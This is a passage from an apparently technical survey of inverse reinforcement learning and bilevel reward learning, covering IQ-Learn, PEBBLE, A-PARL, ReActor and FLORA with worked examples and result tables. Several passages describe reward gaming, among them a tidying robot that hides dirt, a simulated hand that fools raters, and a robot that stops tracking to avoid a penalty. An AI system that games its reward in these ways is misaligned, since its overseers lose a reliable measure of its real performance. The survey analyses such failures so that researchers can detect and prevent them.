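| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

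Inferring a reward clearly beats copying actions when there is so little data. The two new versions have a much smaller advantage over f-IRL. On each of the five tasks, the better version beats f-IRL, but by less than 3% on four of them, and each version loses to f-IRL at least once. Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce IQ-Learn's published results on Ant and Humanoid, so they used the published figures for those tasks. They left out AIRL, which did badly despite a lot of tuning.

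### What demonstrations leave undetermined

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, adding the same constant to every action's reward in a one-step problem leaves the soft response unchanged. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that fixing the reward of one reference action removes this ambiguity when people's choices follow the model. The tidying example sets the reward for idling to zero for this reason.

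The scale of the reward is also unknown unless someone supplies the temperature. A designer who assumed the expert acts at temperature 0.1 would fit w = c = 0.361 to the same demonstrations. That reward produces a good robot at temperature 0.1, but a robot at temperature 1 would clean only 40% of the time and hide the dirt 30% of the time. The opposite mistake does no harm here. A robot at temperature 0.1 trained on w = c = 3.61 would clean almost every time, because the fitted reward ranks cleaning first.

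Tasks with many steps leave much more freedom in the reward. For any function Φ of the state, we can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. These *shaping terms* cancel along a trajectory, just as the values did in the likelihood, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the soft response stays the same. Demonstrations from one environment cannot show whether the fitted reward contains such terms, however many we collect.

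They matter when the environment changes. Suppose a robot's left door leads to the kitchen, where Φ is 10, that Φ is zero everywhere else, and that γ = 0.9. The robot gains 9 for going left and loses 10 when it leaves the kitchen a step later. Discounted to the time of the choice, that loss is 9, so it cancels the gain. A reward that depends on states and actions can store the gain as a bonus of 9 for choosing the left door. If builders then swap the two rooms, the robot still gets the bonus for going left but no longer incurs the later loss that cancelled it.

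A state-only reward gives both doors the same immediate reward, so it cannot contain this bonus. It also cannot represent a preference about actions, such as a dislike of effort. Zeng and colleagues tested the state-only version on two simulated ants with different dynamics, Custom-Ant and Disabled-Ant. In the first test, they gave the algorithm demonstrations from Custom-Ant but trained it in Disabled-Ant. In the second, they inferred a reward in Custom-Ant, then used that reward to train a new policy in Disabled-Ant.

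| Test | IQ-Learn | AIRL | f-IRL | State-only maximum likelihood | Learner given the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations transferred | −12 | −5 | 189 | 222 | 320 |
| Reward transferred | −1 | 130 | 156 | 188 | 320 |

The two state-only methods do best, as the argument about shaping would predict. But a learner trained on the best transferred reward gets only 59% of the return of one trained on the true reward.

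Demonstrations are least informative about actions that the expert never takes. With 20 demonstrations, there is a 36% chance that the tidying expert never hides the dirt. In that case the likelihood keeps rising with c, so the fitted c depends on how the designer regularises the fit or when training stops. This is fairly harmless because the robot still learns to avoid hiding the dirt. Leaving actions off the list of options during fitting is more dangerous, because the soft response formula assumes that the list is complete.

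Suppose a new robot can also throw the clutter out of the window, which gives visible tidiness of 1 and no hidden dirt. The reward with w = c = 3.61 gives this action 3.61, more than cleaning, so the robot would choose it 65% of the time. If the action had been on the list from the start, the learner would have tried it, and the likelihood gradient would have lowered w to about 1.01. The robot would still throw the clutter out 44% of the time, because the reward has no feature that distinguishes this action.

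### Learning from a fixed dataset

The learner's half of the gradient comes from trajectories of the current policy. Collecting them may be dangerous or expensive, for example when the policy drives a car or chooses a medical treatment. *Offline* methods use only a fixed set of recorded transitions.

One approach is to learn a model of the environment from the recordings and run the policy inside it. The model is unreliable where there are few recordings, and the learner can exploit its errors just as it can exploit those of a reward model. In inverse reinforcement learning, the model's errors also affect the reward. Trajectories generated in the model enter the gradient with a minus sign, so the update lowers the reward for behaviour that a real robot might never be able to produce.

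Offline maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, as Park (2025) describes it in *BiCQL-ML*, therefore adds a penalty to the lower level for state-action pairs where the model is uncertain:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ(r(s, a; w) + U(s, a) + entropy)] over π, within the learned model,

where U is negative in unfamiliar territory. The upper objective becomes a surrogate for the likelihood. The values in the original derivation cancel only if the expert's trajectories and the learner's predictions follow the same dynamics, and a learned model makes them differ.

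Park proposes a method that avoids both the model and the explicit policy. The lower level uses *conservative Q-learning*, which fits Q to the current reward while adding the penalty

α(log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)),

where a is the action in the dataset and the sum runs over all actions b. This pushes Q down for actions that the dataset lacks. The upper level is supposed to raise the likelihood of the expert's actions under a policy proportional to exp(Q). But Park's update holds Q fixed, and w affects the likelihood only through Q, so the gradient is zero. A full hypergradient would follow the effect of w through Q. Park instead fits the reward by regression to Q(s, a) − γV(s′), the part of Q that future value does not account for.

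The information about the expert comes from the conservative penalty, which is the negative log-probability of the recorded action, apart from the factor α. Minimising it therefore maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions. The regression alone provides no information about the expert. If Q solved its equation exactly for the current reward, the regression target would equal that reward on average, and the reward would not change.

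In a one-step problem, the method therefore converges to a policy that reproduces the action frequencies in the dataset. With the tidying expert's data, this again gives w = c = 3.61. If half the recordings came from a robot acting at random, cleaning would lead hiding and idling by only 1.17 instead of 2.89. So the quality of the data used for Q matters as much as the quality of the demonstrations.

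Park reports that the method outperforms behaviour cloning and two other imitation methods, DAC and ValueDICE, on MuJoCo tasks. The theory is weaker. The convergence proof assumes that each round of updates brings any two rewards closer together, which is most of what it needs to show. Another theorem states that the expert takes a highest-valued action in every state it visits. That cannot be true of the soft expert that the proof assumes, which sometimes takes worse actions.

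### Experts who react to the learner

In the methods described so far, the expert acts alone and the learner watches. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where the two affect each other. In one example, a person walks through a maze whose doors only a robot can open. The robot has to infer where the person is going, and the doors it opens determine which of the person's moves it sees. In another, a car and a pedestrian cross the same junction with different aims.

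The learner knows its own reward but not the expert's, and the two levels swap their usual roles. The lower level infers the expert's reward from their interactions by maximum likelihood, using the same difference of reward-gradient totals as before and a small penalty on large parameters. The upper level chooses the learner's actions to maximise the learner's own return, given what it would infer.

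The shortcut that removed the Hessian does not work at the upper level, because the lower level does not optimise the learner's return, and so a change in the inferred reward has a first-order effect on that return. Mao and colleagues use the implicit formula for the hypergradient and approximate its second derivatives by perturbing all the parameters at once in a random direction, then comparing gradients at the two perturbed points. Computation then grows in proportion to the trajectory length H instead of H². They prove convergence at a rate of 1/√K over K outer rounds. In four experiments, the method performed about as well as baselines that had extra information.

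When the data depend on the learner's behaviour, the learner can act in ways that make the data less informative, a problem that does not arise with passive observation. For example, a car that never slows down will mostly observe pedestrians waiting at the kerb, and it can infer little from this about where they want to go. Maximising return under the current reward estimate does not directly encourage the learner to take actions that would improve that estimate.

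### Language models trained from demonstrations

Text generation fits the same framework. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The environment only appends each token to the text. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of RLHF, directly maximises the log-probability of the expert's tokens and involves no reward.

If the reward can take any value for every answer, its soft response can match the demonstrations exactly, but so can a sufficiently flexible policy trained by supervised learning. This raises the question of what the reward adds. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, without discounting, token-level fine-tuning is equivalent to a reduced form of the IQ-Learn objective. A fine-tuned model therefore contains a reward for every token, up to shaping terms. *Beyond Imitation* extracts this reward, subtracts a baseline,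 and uses the result to train the model further by reinforcement learning.

A separate reward can still help. It may generalise better than the policy if it uses fewer features, it can score answers the expert never wrote, and it can train the model on its own output. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, pursue the first advantage by training a small discriminator on a few interpretable features of whole answers to separate demonstrations from the model's samples. They report improvements from using it to rank candidate answers and as a reward for further training, with and without prior supervised fine-tuning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts AIRL to worked solutions. The learned reward can score a whole solution or its individual steps, and can help locate errors in the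 reasoning.

Demonstrations show what an expert does but say little about which alternatives would be unacceptable. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, argue that this matters most in safety-related tasks, where the boundary has to be precise. They combine demonstrations and comparisons in a single upper-level objective:

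maximise λ × (log-likelihood of demonstrations under π_w) + (log-likelihood of comparisons under r) over w,

where π_w is the soft response to r with a KL penalty towards a reference policy. With λ = 0, the upper level no longer involves the policy and the problem splits into the two stages of standard RLHF. With λ above 0, the gradient is the usual fit to comparisons plus λ times the expert-minus-learner difference, and it still needs no Hessian.

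We can illustrate the combination with the tidying robot by adding the 90/5/5 demonstrations, with λ = 1, to the comparisons from the start. In those comparisons, people chose cleaning over idling 69% of the time and never saw hiding.

| Evidence | w | c | Clean | Hide | Idle | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, with c held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.168 | −0.083 |
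| Demonstrations | 3.61 | 3.61 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.850 |
| Both | 1.86 | 3.11 | 0.775 | 0.050 | 0.175 | 0.725 |

The demonstrations provide information about c that the comparisons lack. The two sources disagree about how strongly people prefer cleaning to idling. The demonstrations imply that people would choose cleaning 95% of the time, but the raters chose it 69% of the time, and the joint reward predicts 82%. The model assumes that people are as consistent when they act as when they judge, which may not be true. In this example, adding the comparisons makes the robot perform worse than it would with demonstrations alone.

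Li and colleagues report that the joint method outperforms existing alignment algorithms by large margins on language models and MuJoCo tasks, especially when one kind of data is scarce or poor, which is where one would expect pooling to help most. They acknowledge that joint training may take considerably more computation than training in stages. The comparisons in their objective come from a fixed dataset, so only the demonstration term depends on the learner's current behaviour.

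Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, apply the same structure to prediction in general. Their upper level maximises the likelihood of the recorded outputs. Their lower level trains the model by policy gradient on a reward for producing an output ŷ when the recorded one is y, plus λ times the entropy. With a single number to predict and the reward −u(ŷ − y)², the solution is short. If the model's mean is right and its variance is b, the lower level maximises −ub + (λ/2) log b plus a constant, which gives b = λ/(2u). The likelihood is highest when b equals the variance σ² of the data, and therefore

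u = λ/(2σ²).

The noisier the data, the smaller the penalty should be. With λ = 1 and σ² = 4, the best u is 0.125. Setting u = 1 would give the model a variance of 0.5, which is far too low.

They tested this on two classification datasets, using the formula with an estimated variance, and on predicting how the simulated Half-Cheetah moves. For Half-Cheetah, they also solved the bilevel problem by implicit differentiation. The Half-Cheetah columns, where lower is better, give the range over three datasets.

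| Training method | Credit default accuracy | Poker accuracy | Half-Cheetah squared error | Half-Cheetah negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 79.8% | 48.6% | 4.25 to 5.39 | 0.47 to 0.73 |
| Policy gradient, u = 1 | 75.5% | 38.2% | 1.74 to 2.41 | 4.20 to 7.96 |
| Policy gradient, u from the formula | 82.0% | 52.4% | 1.98 to 2.74 | 2.67 to 2.90 |
| Policy gradient, u from the bilevel solver | – | – | 1.76 to 2.31 | 2.08 to 2.32 |

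Choosing u well clearly improves on the untuned reward. The improvement over ordinary maximum likelihood is harder to interpret. On Half-Cheetah, the bilevel solver has much lower squared error, but so does the untuned reward, which suggests that most of the gain comes from training on squared distance. Direct training is about three to four times better on the likelihood, which the upper level is supposed to maximise. The classification gains come from a formula derived for Gaussian data. On the credit data, where most people do not default, the area under the ROC curve, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, rises only from 70.5 to 71.3.

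None of these experiments involves a language model, and Benechehab and colleagues leave that to future work. Their reward also compares each output with a recorded answer, so it cannot score a reply to a prompt that has no recorded answer.

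## Learning and shaping rewards for robots

The choice of bilevel problem depends on the evidence available, which for a robot is usually recordings of people moving, human comparisons between clips of robot behaviour, or a signal that the task has succeeded. Recordings are suited to fitting the cost weights used by a trajectory planner. Comparisons are suited to training a reward model along with the policy, and a success signal is suited to searching for extra rewards that speed up learning.

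### Recorded motions

Control engineers use the name *inverse optimal control* for inferring a cost from observed motion, where a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. *Inverse Optimal Control for Deterministic Continuous time Nonlinear Systems* defines the task as finding a cost for which the observed motion is optimal, and builds that cost from known basis functions:

cost(x; w) = Σ wₖφₖ(x),

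where x is a whole trajectory and each φₖ measures something such as duration, effort or jerkiness. The bilevel version is

minimise ‖x*(w) − x_rec‖² over w, where x*(w) minimises cost(x; w) over the motions the body can perform,

and x_rec is the recorded motion. The upper level proposes weights, a trajectory optimiser computes the best motion for them, and the distance between that motion and the recording becomes the score for the weights. Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning asks how probable the recording is under a soft response, but here the lower level returns a single best trajectory. Each score requires a full run of the optimiser. With only a handful of weights to find, a search without derivatives is often good enough.

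*An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Human Motion Modeling* (Mombaur, Laumond and Truong, 2011) proposed inverse optimal control as a way to transfer human motion to humanoid robots. Copying joint angles works badly when the bodies differ, but a robot can use its own body to minimise a cost fitted to human motion. Hoogerwerf (2018) applied a bilevel fit to human pointing motions to make a robot's movements easier for its human co-workers to predict. *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach for the Transfer of Human Walking Motions* (Clever and Mombaur) addresses walking in constrained spaces. It describes people and humanoids with one simplified model, which represents the centre of mass, feet and upper body and replaces the knees with springy telescopic legs. Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021) also want simple models that can represent complex humanoid behaviour, in *A Robustness Analysis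 of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*.

A small example shows what the recording can and can't determine. A person crosses a room and swings out x metres from the straight line to keep away from a table. Let the cost be

w₁x² + w₂(1 − x)²,

where the first term is the effort of the detour and the second is the discomfort of passing near the table. The best detour is x* = w₂/(w₁ + w₂). If the recording shows x = 0.25, the upper level fits it perfectly with w₂ = w₁/3. It cannot find the scale of the weights, because doubling both leaves the path unchanged.

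### Replacing the optimiser with its optimality conditions

The inner optimisation takes most of the computation, but it can be avoided. At an optimum, the gradient of the cost is zero unless a constraint stops the cost from falling further. More precisely, the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions* require the gradient of the cost to equal a combination of the gradients of the active constraints, with multipliers of the right sign.

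In *Inverse KKT*, and in a later journal version with Vien, Englert and Toussaint assume that the demonstrations already satisfy these conditions for some unknown problem. They put the recorded motion into the conditions and find the weights that bring them closest to holding. When the cost is linear in its weights, this is a quadratic program, a standard problem that solvers handle quickly. They developed the method for manipulation, where contact between the hand and an object imposes constraints.

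For the walker, the slope of the cost at x = 0.25 is 0.5w₁ − 1.5w₂. Setting it to zero gives w₂ = w₁/3, the same answer as before, and doesn't require planning a path. Setting both weights to zero would also satisfy the condition, so the fit needs a normalisation such as w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Now suppose that a chair blocks the straight line, so that x must be at least 0.25. The condition becomes

0.5w₁ − 1.5w₂ = μ, with μ ≥ 0,

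where μ is the multiplier for the chair. Any w₂ between 0 and w₁/3 now explains the recording. The person may dislike the table a little or not at all, because the chair alone accounts for the detour. A designer who leaves the chair out of the model will infer a dislike of tables, and the robot will swing wide in rooms that have no chair.

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* addresses this ambiguity by using the KKT conditions to infer constraints that several tasks share when the cost is only partly known. The method allows demonstrations that are only approximately locally optimal, because people are not always experts at the task.

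The shortcut can mislead because a small slope does not always mean that the recorded path is close to the optimum. Suppose the slope of one candidate cost grows by 0.02 for each metre from its optimum, while the slope of another grows by 2. A recording 50 cm from the first optimum has a slope of 0.01, while a recording 1 cm from the second has a slope of 0.02. The inverse KKT fit would select the first cost, even though a robot that minimised it would end up 50 cm from the recording. The KKT conditions can also hold at a maximum or a saddle point. It is therefore worth running the trajectory optimiser once on the fitted weights and comparing the result with the recording.

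### Adjusting the motion while the policy trains

A robot may also be unable to perform the recorded motion at all, for example because its arms are too short or because it has no hands for a handstand. *ReActor* (Müller, Serifi and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a bilevel problem in which the upper level adjusts the motion the robot has to follow. The user pairs human body parts with robot ones, such as forearm with forearm. The parameters p then shift and rotate each human body part's target and raise or lower the whole motion. The lower level trains a policy with a reward for tracking the adjusted motion g(p), so changing p changes the reward.

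The upper-level loss measures the gap between g and the robot's motion s. An exact gradient would need the derivative of the trained robot's motion with respect to the reference. Müller and colleagues avoid computing this derivative by assuming that when the reference moves by one unit, the robot's motion moves by α units in the same direction, for some α between 0 and 1. The gradient is then 1 − α times the derivative of the loss with the robot's motion held fixed. Since 1 − α only rescales the step, the solver needs neither a Hessian nor the value of α.

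The simplified formula is exact in a simple case. Suppose a robot's hand settles at height s = αg + (1 − α)h, where g is the reference height and h is the height that suits the robot best. The squared error (g − s)² has derivative 2(1 − α)(g − s) with respect to g, which agrees with the formula. If the hand overreacted, so that α were 1.2, the true derivative would have the opposite sign and the updates would increase the error.

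In the example, the updates also move g towards h, the height that is easy for the robot, whether or not that resembles what the human did. Müller and colleagues limit the size of each adjustment and keep the adjustment constant over time, so the upper level can shift a hand wave but cannot flatten it.

They use a two-timescale scheme, updating p at every iteration of policy training. Training on AMASS, a large collection of human motion capture, took about six hours on one graphics card. The table compares the results with those of GMR and OmniRetarget, which fit poses by optimisation before any policy training. G1 and Lima are humanoid robots, 1.27 m and 0.84 m tall respectively. The last column gives the success rate of new policies trained to follow each method's output.

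| Robot | Method | Frames with body parts overlapping | Foot sliding (cm/s) | Tracking success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | GMR | 7% | 1.25 | 89.9% |
| G1 | OmniRetarget | 12% | 2.00 | 95.5% |
| G1 | ReActor | 0% | 0.17 | 97.5% |
| Lima | GMR | 4% | 1.97 | 91.2% |
| Lima | OmniRetarget | 9% | 2.40 | 79.9% |
| Lima | ReActor | 0% | 0.47 | 95.1% |

ReActor is better on every measure, although OmniRetarget's poor result on Lima may be partly due to settings that nobody tuned for that robot. None of these measures depends on how closely the robot's motion resembles the person's. A robot that stood still throughout would do well on all of them. The evidence for resemblance comes from videos and from training curves, where the upper level reduces the tracking loss. Some of that reduction is automatic, because the upper level can change the reference used to compute the loss.

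The learner can exploit its reward. The simulation lets the policy apply an artificial force to the robot's torso, for motions that would otherwise be impossible, and the reward penalises that force. When Müller and colleagues retargeted human motion to a four-legged robot, in one case the robot stopped tracking the reference motion because this reduced the penalty. The upper level cannot correct this by itself, because the weight on the force penalty is not among its parameters and it can lower its own loss by moving the reference towards what the robot does instead. Müller and colleagues report that this weight is the most sensitive setting in the method. Raising it makes motions more realistic but causes more failures on hard ones.

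### Human comparisons

PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021, is the usual starting point for learning robot rewards from comparisons. It alternates between the reward and the policy in a loop:

1. The robot first explores without any task reward, seeking out varied states so that the early clips are worth comparing.
2. A teacher compares pairs of clips, and a Bradley-Terry fit updates the reward model.
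3. The algorithm recalculates the reward of every stored experience under the new model.
4. The policy trains on the relabelled experience and produces new clips, and the loop returns to step 2.

Relabelling greatly reduces the amount of new experience a robot needs. If the tidying robot has already hidden dirt a hundred times when the raters first object, relabelling all hundred records with the new reward lets it learn not to hide dirt without having to do so again. But like other alternating methods, PEBBLE does not calculate how the policy will respond to a change in the reward.

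*Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) fits the reward in two levels. In the inner level, the robot learns a policy and a Q-function, which estimates the long-run reward for each action. The outer level adjusts the reward so that the Q-function agrees better with people's comparisons. Judging the reward by the Q-function it produces makes the method most useful when there are few labels. In simulated locomotion and manipulation, it did better than earlier methods when feedback was limited.

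Judging a reward by the behaviour of a partly trained learner can distort the reward. Suppose that, in a one-step task, the robot's Q-values start at zero and have moved a tenth of the way towards the rewards. A 69% preference requires the Q-values to differ by 0.8, so the rewards would have to differ by 8. The outer level has to shrink this reward gap as the Q-values approach the rewards, or the robot will end up optimising much harder than the comparisons justify.

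A-PARL also differentiates through the learner, but while Meta-Reward-Net accounts for how the reward affects the learner's values, A-PARL accounts for how the reward affects which clips people will compare.

### A-PARL's experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged body walk (Walker), opening a door (DoorOpen) and pressing a button (ButtonPress). They compared it with PEBBLE, with SURF (a version of PEBBLE that adds unlabelled data and data augmentation), and with a learner given the true reward. They averaged all results over five random seeds.

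The teachers were programs because human preferences were hard to get. Each program preferred the clip with the higher true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes added to make it behave more like a person. A-PARL performed nearly as well as the learner given the true reward. In the best case it needed 63% fewer samples, but that figure leaves out the extra computation for second derivatives.

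They also checked for reward gaming. They rendered the behaviour of A-PARL and PEBBLE on DoorOpen early in training, when the agent had already reached high reward. A-PARL's robot opened the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck. They concluded from this that their agent had learned the desired behaviour instead of exploiting errors in the fitted reward.

The comparison supports very little of that conclusion, because it rules out gaming only in the trajectory shown, at that stage of training, on one task. If a quarter of trained policies gamed the reward, a single rendering would still show no gaming three times in four. Even if renderings from all five seeds showed none, that would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with gaming in up to 45% of runs. PEBBLE's failure isn't clearly gaming either, since a robot that gets stuck may have a poor reward or may have learned too little so far.

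A better test would plot the learned reward and the true return together through a long training run and look for the point where they diverge. Chakraborty and colleagues had both quantities, since their simulated teachers used the true reward. But a test with such teachers would still miss one important way of gaming the reward. Because they read the true reward directly, a robot cannot fool them with a misleading camera angle, as the simulated hand that only seemed to be grasping an object fooled human raters.

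### A sparse task reward and a hint

In many robot tasks, the designer can detect success automatically, for example when a peg is fully in its hole, but the robot rarely succeeds by chance. Designers often add a hint, such as a reward for moving the peg closer to the hole. A good hint speeds up learning, but a bad one misdirects the robot.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the upper level decide how much attention the hint deserves. The learner trains on

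r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a),

where r is the trusted task reward, f is the hint and z is a learned weight. The upper level adjusts z to maximise the return under r alone. A weight of zero ignores the hint, and a negative weight reverses it.

The tidying robot illustrates all these cases. Suppose the trusted reward is the true value and the robot gives a soft response at temperature 1. One hint rewards visible tidiness, and the other rewards idling, perhaps because the designer wanted to save the battery. The table gives the mean true value for a single weight z on each hint.

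| Weight z | Tidiness hint | Idling hint |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.461 | 0.680 |
| 0 (no hint) | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0.627 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The best weight on tidiness is about 1.45, which gives 0.632. The robot gamed this hint when it was the only reward. Here the trusted reward already discourages hiding the dirt, so a moderate weight on tidiness mostly reduces idling. At z = 10, hiding and cleaning earn the same total reward and the benefit is gone. The idling hint is harmful at any positive weight, but the upper level can give it a negative weight to penalise idling.

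Hu and colleagues found the same range of outcomes in experiments on simulated robots and on a sparse-reward version of cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart). Their algorithms used helpful hints, ignored unhelpful ones, and sometimes turned an unhelpful hint into a helpful one.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, also learn how to blend the designer's heuristics with the task reward. The learned reward can compensate for flaws in the reinforcement learning algorithm as well as in the heuristics. They tested heuristics of varying quality, some of them harmful, on problems ranging from small examples to high-dimensional control, and found the method robust to bad heuristics. They also examined *potential-based shaping*, in which the heuristic takes the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential. This shaping preserves the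 optimal policy, but that is little help if the learner never gets near it, and they found settings where shaping often made learning considerably worse.

The upper level can detect a bad hint only if the robot sometimes earns the task reward. Suppose an untrained robot succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and the upper level evaluates each weight on a hundred attempts. About nine evaluations in ten will contain no successes, and so give no basis for preferring one weight to another. Learned shaping therefore works best when the learner already succeeds sometimes, or when the starting hint is good enough to produce some successes.

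### Shaping from an agent's mistakes

A trained agent that performs badly can supply the hint itself. Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, start from a policy that has stopped improving and apply maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning to its behaviour. The result r̂ is a reward that the agent behaves as though it were optimising. They treat the difference from the task reward r as a measure of what the agent got wrong, and train a new policy on

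r(s, a) + θ(s, a)(r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)),

where the upper level learns θ to maximise the return under r. They also look for specific mistakes. For each recorded action, they compute how much more long-run reward the best alternative would have brought, and list the K worst cases. The lower level then trains under a constraint that limits how often the policy repeats them.

Suppose an earlier tidying robot learned to value the actions clean, hide and idle at 0.8, 1 and 0, where the true values are 1, −1 and 0. Subtracting the learned values from the true ones gives 0.2, −2 and 0. With θ = 1, the new rewards are 1.2, −3 and 0. At temperature 1, they raise the mean true value to 0.748, from 0.575 with the plain task reward.

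Liu and Zhu tested the method on four simulated bodies that received their accumulated reward only every 20 steps. They first trained a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC) until it stopped improving, then compared several ways of improving it further. RICE retrains from the most influential states, self-imitation trains the policy to repeat past successes, and the learned bonus comes from Zheng, Oh and Singh. The figures are mean returns over five seeds.

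| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 383 | 193 | 135 | 68 |
| RICE | 456 | 233 | 177 | 77 |
| Self-imitation | 510 | 263 | 172 | 81 |
| Learned bonus | 548 | 247 | 205 | 78 |
| UTILITY, constraint only | 422 | 210 | 176 | 75 |
| UTILITY, shaping only | 696 | 289 | 211 | 88 |
| UTILITY, both parts | 716 | 318 | 243 | 106 |

The full method is clearly the best, and most of its gain comes from the learned reward rather than the constraint. Liu and Zhu state that the constraint alone beats RICE, but RICE is slightly ahead on all four tasks in their own figures.

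They also treat the higher returns as evidence that their explanations of the agent's mistakes are correct. This is a weak test, because a reward can improve training without correctly explaining the mistakes. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so r − r̂ depends partly on which of them the inverse method returns. They prove that, for finite state and action spaces, the algorithm approaches an optimal policy as the numbers of outer and middle iterations grow without limit. The proof does not cover the simulated bodies, which have continuous states and actions.

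### A nested search with no learner inside

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FLORA, a system that learns a reward from five demonstrations and writes it as a short computer program. FLORA uses two nested loops, but neither contains a model of the learner. A large language model proposes programs that estimate progress from the movements of the relevant objects, such as a gripper and a lid. The inner loop tunes each program's adjustable numbers, such as distance thresholds, by Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching with few trials. The outer loop keeps the best programs and returns them, with their scores, to the language model for improvement.

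Both loops use the same kind of score, a weighted sum of three quantities:

- how often the program's estimate of the current stage of the task matches labels that a language model assigned
- how steadily estimated progress rises with time in the demonstrations
- how often the resulting shaping reward is zero or positive.

The inner loop uses three of the five demonstrations, and the outer loop uses the other two to help reject programs that have memorised the first three. Neither loop trains a policy, so the score doesn't measure how a robot would respond to the reward. As in the fit-first sequence, that response appears only when a robot trains on the finished reward.

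This makes the search practical. Training a policy on a real robot arm could take up to an hour for each candidate program, while the whole offline search takes between one and eight hours. However, a bad reward can still score well. If five demonstrations show a room becoming visibly tidier as someone cleans it, a program that measures visible tidiness gets a perfect score for steady progress, and the search can't detect that a robot could earn the same reward by hiding the dirt.

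FLORA's results show that estimates can follow successful attempts closely and still rank attempts poorly. When Xu and colleagues replaced the programs with a neural network trained on the same score, its estimates followed the course of successful attempts slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.99 against 0.97). But it was worse at ranking successful, partly successful and random attempts, where the correlation with the simulator's ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.60. In another test, all five demonstrations were noisy and the objects were in new positions. The programs followed successful attempts with a correlation of 1.00, but their correlation with the correct ranking was only 0.13.

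The finished reward nevertheless worked well on a real Franka robot arm. The table gives the number of successes in 20 attempts after 20 and 60 minutes of training. ReWiND is a learned visual reward model, and the sparse reward comes from a classifier that detects success.

| Task | Sparse, 60 min | ReWiND, 20 min | FLORA, 20 min | ReWiND, 60 min | FLORA, 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 0 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
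| Insert a peg | 8 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

FLORA's reward also worked with changed positions, camera angles and boxes. After 30 minutes of training on each variant, the robot opened the box in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts, compared with 0 to 10 for ReWiND. The reward uses the relative motion of objects instead of raw images, which probably explains much of this robustness.

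Xu and colleagues say that their use of potential-based shaping eliminates reward hacking "by construction". The theorem they rely on shows that shaping preserves whatever policy is optimal for the success signal, so if a robot can fool the success classifier, shaping will preserve that too. The theorem is also about optimal policies, and a robot learns from its reward long before its policy is optimal. For example, when a peg jams, the robot may have to pull it back before trying again. If estimated progress goes from 0.6 to 0.4 and then to 1, the shaping reward without discounting is −0.2 and then +0.6. The total is correct, but the robot receives the penalty first, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this discourages such recovery.

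FLORA also gives a bonus for each new *milestone*, or level of progress, and doesn't take it back if the robot later drops the object. The bonus cancels out of the comparison between policies in an endless discounted task, but it may not in an episode that stops at a fixed time. Suppose there are four milestones worth 0.5 each and success is worth 1. A cautious robot that always reaches three milestones but never finishes gets 1.5. A bolder one that finishes 40% of the time, for a reward of 3, and otherwise reaches no milestone averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The cautious robot therefore scores higher under the shaped reward. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode would restore the guarantee but remove the lasting credit that the milestones were meant to provide.

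### From simulation to hardware

Most of these methods train the lower level in simulation, where the reward can rely on things a real robot lacks, such as ReActor's artificial force. Müller and colleagues therefore use the simulated policy only to produce reference motions, then train a separate policy without the force and run that on the physical Lima robot. Their videos show difficult motions within the robot's limits, but the paper gives success rates only for simulation.

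A sensor can fail in a similar way. Suppose the tidying robot trains in simulation with a penalty of 0.3 for hidden dirt, and always takes the action with the highest reward. Cleaning earns 0.8 and hiding the dirt earns 0.7 after the penalty, so it cleans. If the real sensor detects hidden dirt only 60% of the time, the average penalty drops to 0.18 and hiding earns 0.82. A robot that stopped learning after simulation would keep cleaning, but one that kept learning from the real sensor would start to hide the dirt. FLORA avoids the gap between simulated and real rewards by training on the real arm, which limits it to tasks where a robot can safely fail many times.

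| Evidence | What the upper level chooses | What the lower level returns | Usual failure | Step to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded motions (inverse optimal control) | Cost weights | Planned trajectory | Mistakes a constraint for a preference | Human and robot bodies differ |
| Recorded motions (ReActor) | Adjustments to the reference motion | Tracking policy | Reference drifts towards easy motions, or the robot stops tracking | Needs a new policy without the artificial force |
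| Comparisons (Meta-Reward-Net, A-PARL) | Reward model | Q-function or policy | Reward is wrong outside the compared clips | Tests used simulated robots, and A-PARL's raters could not be fooled |
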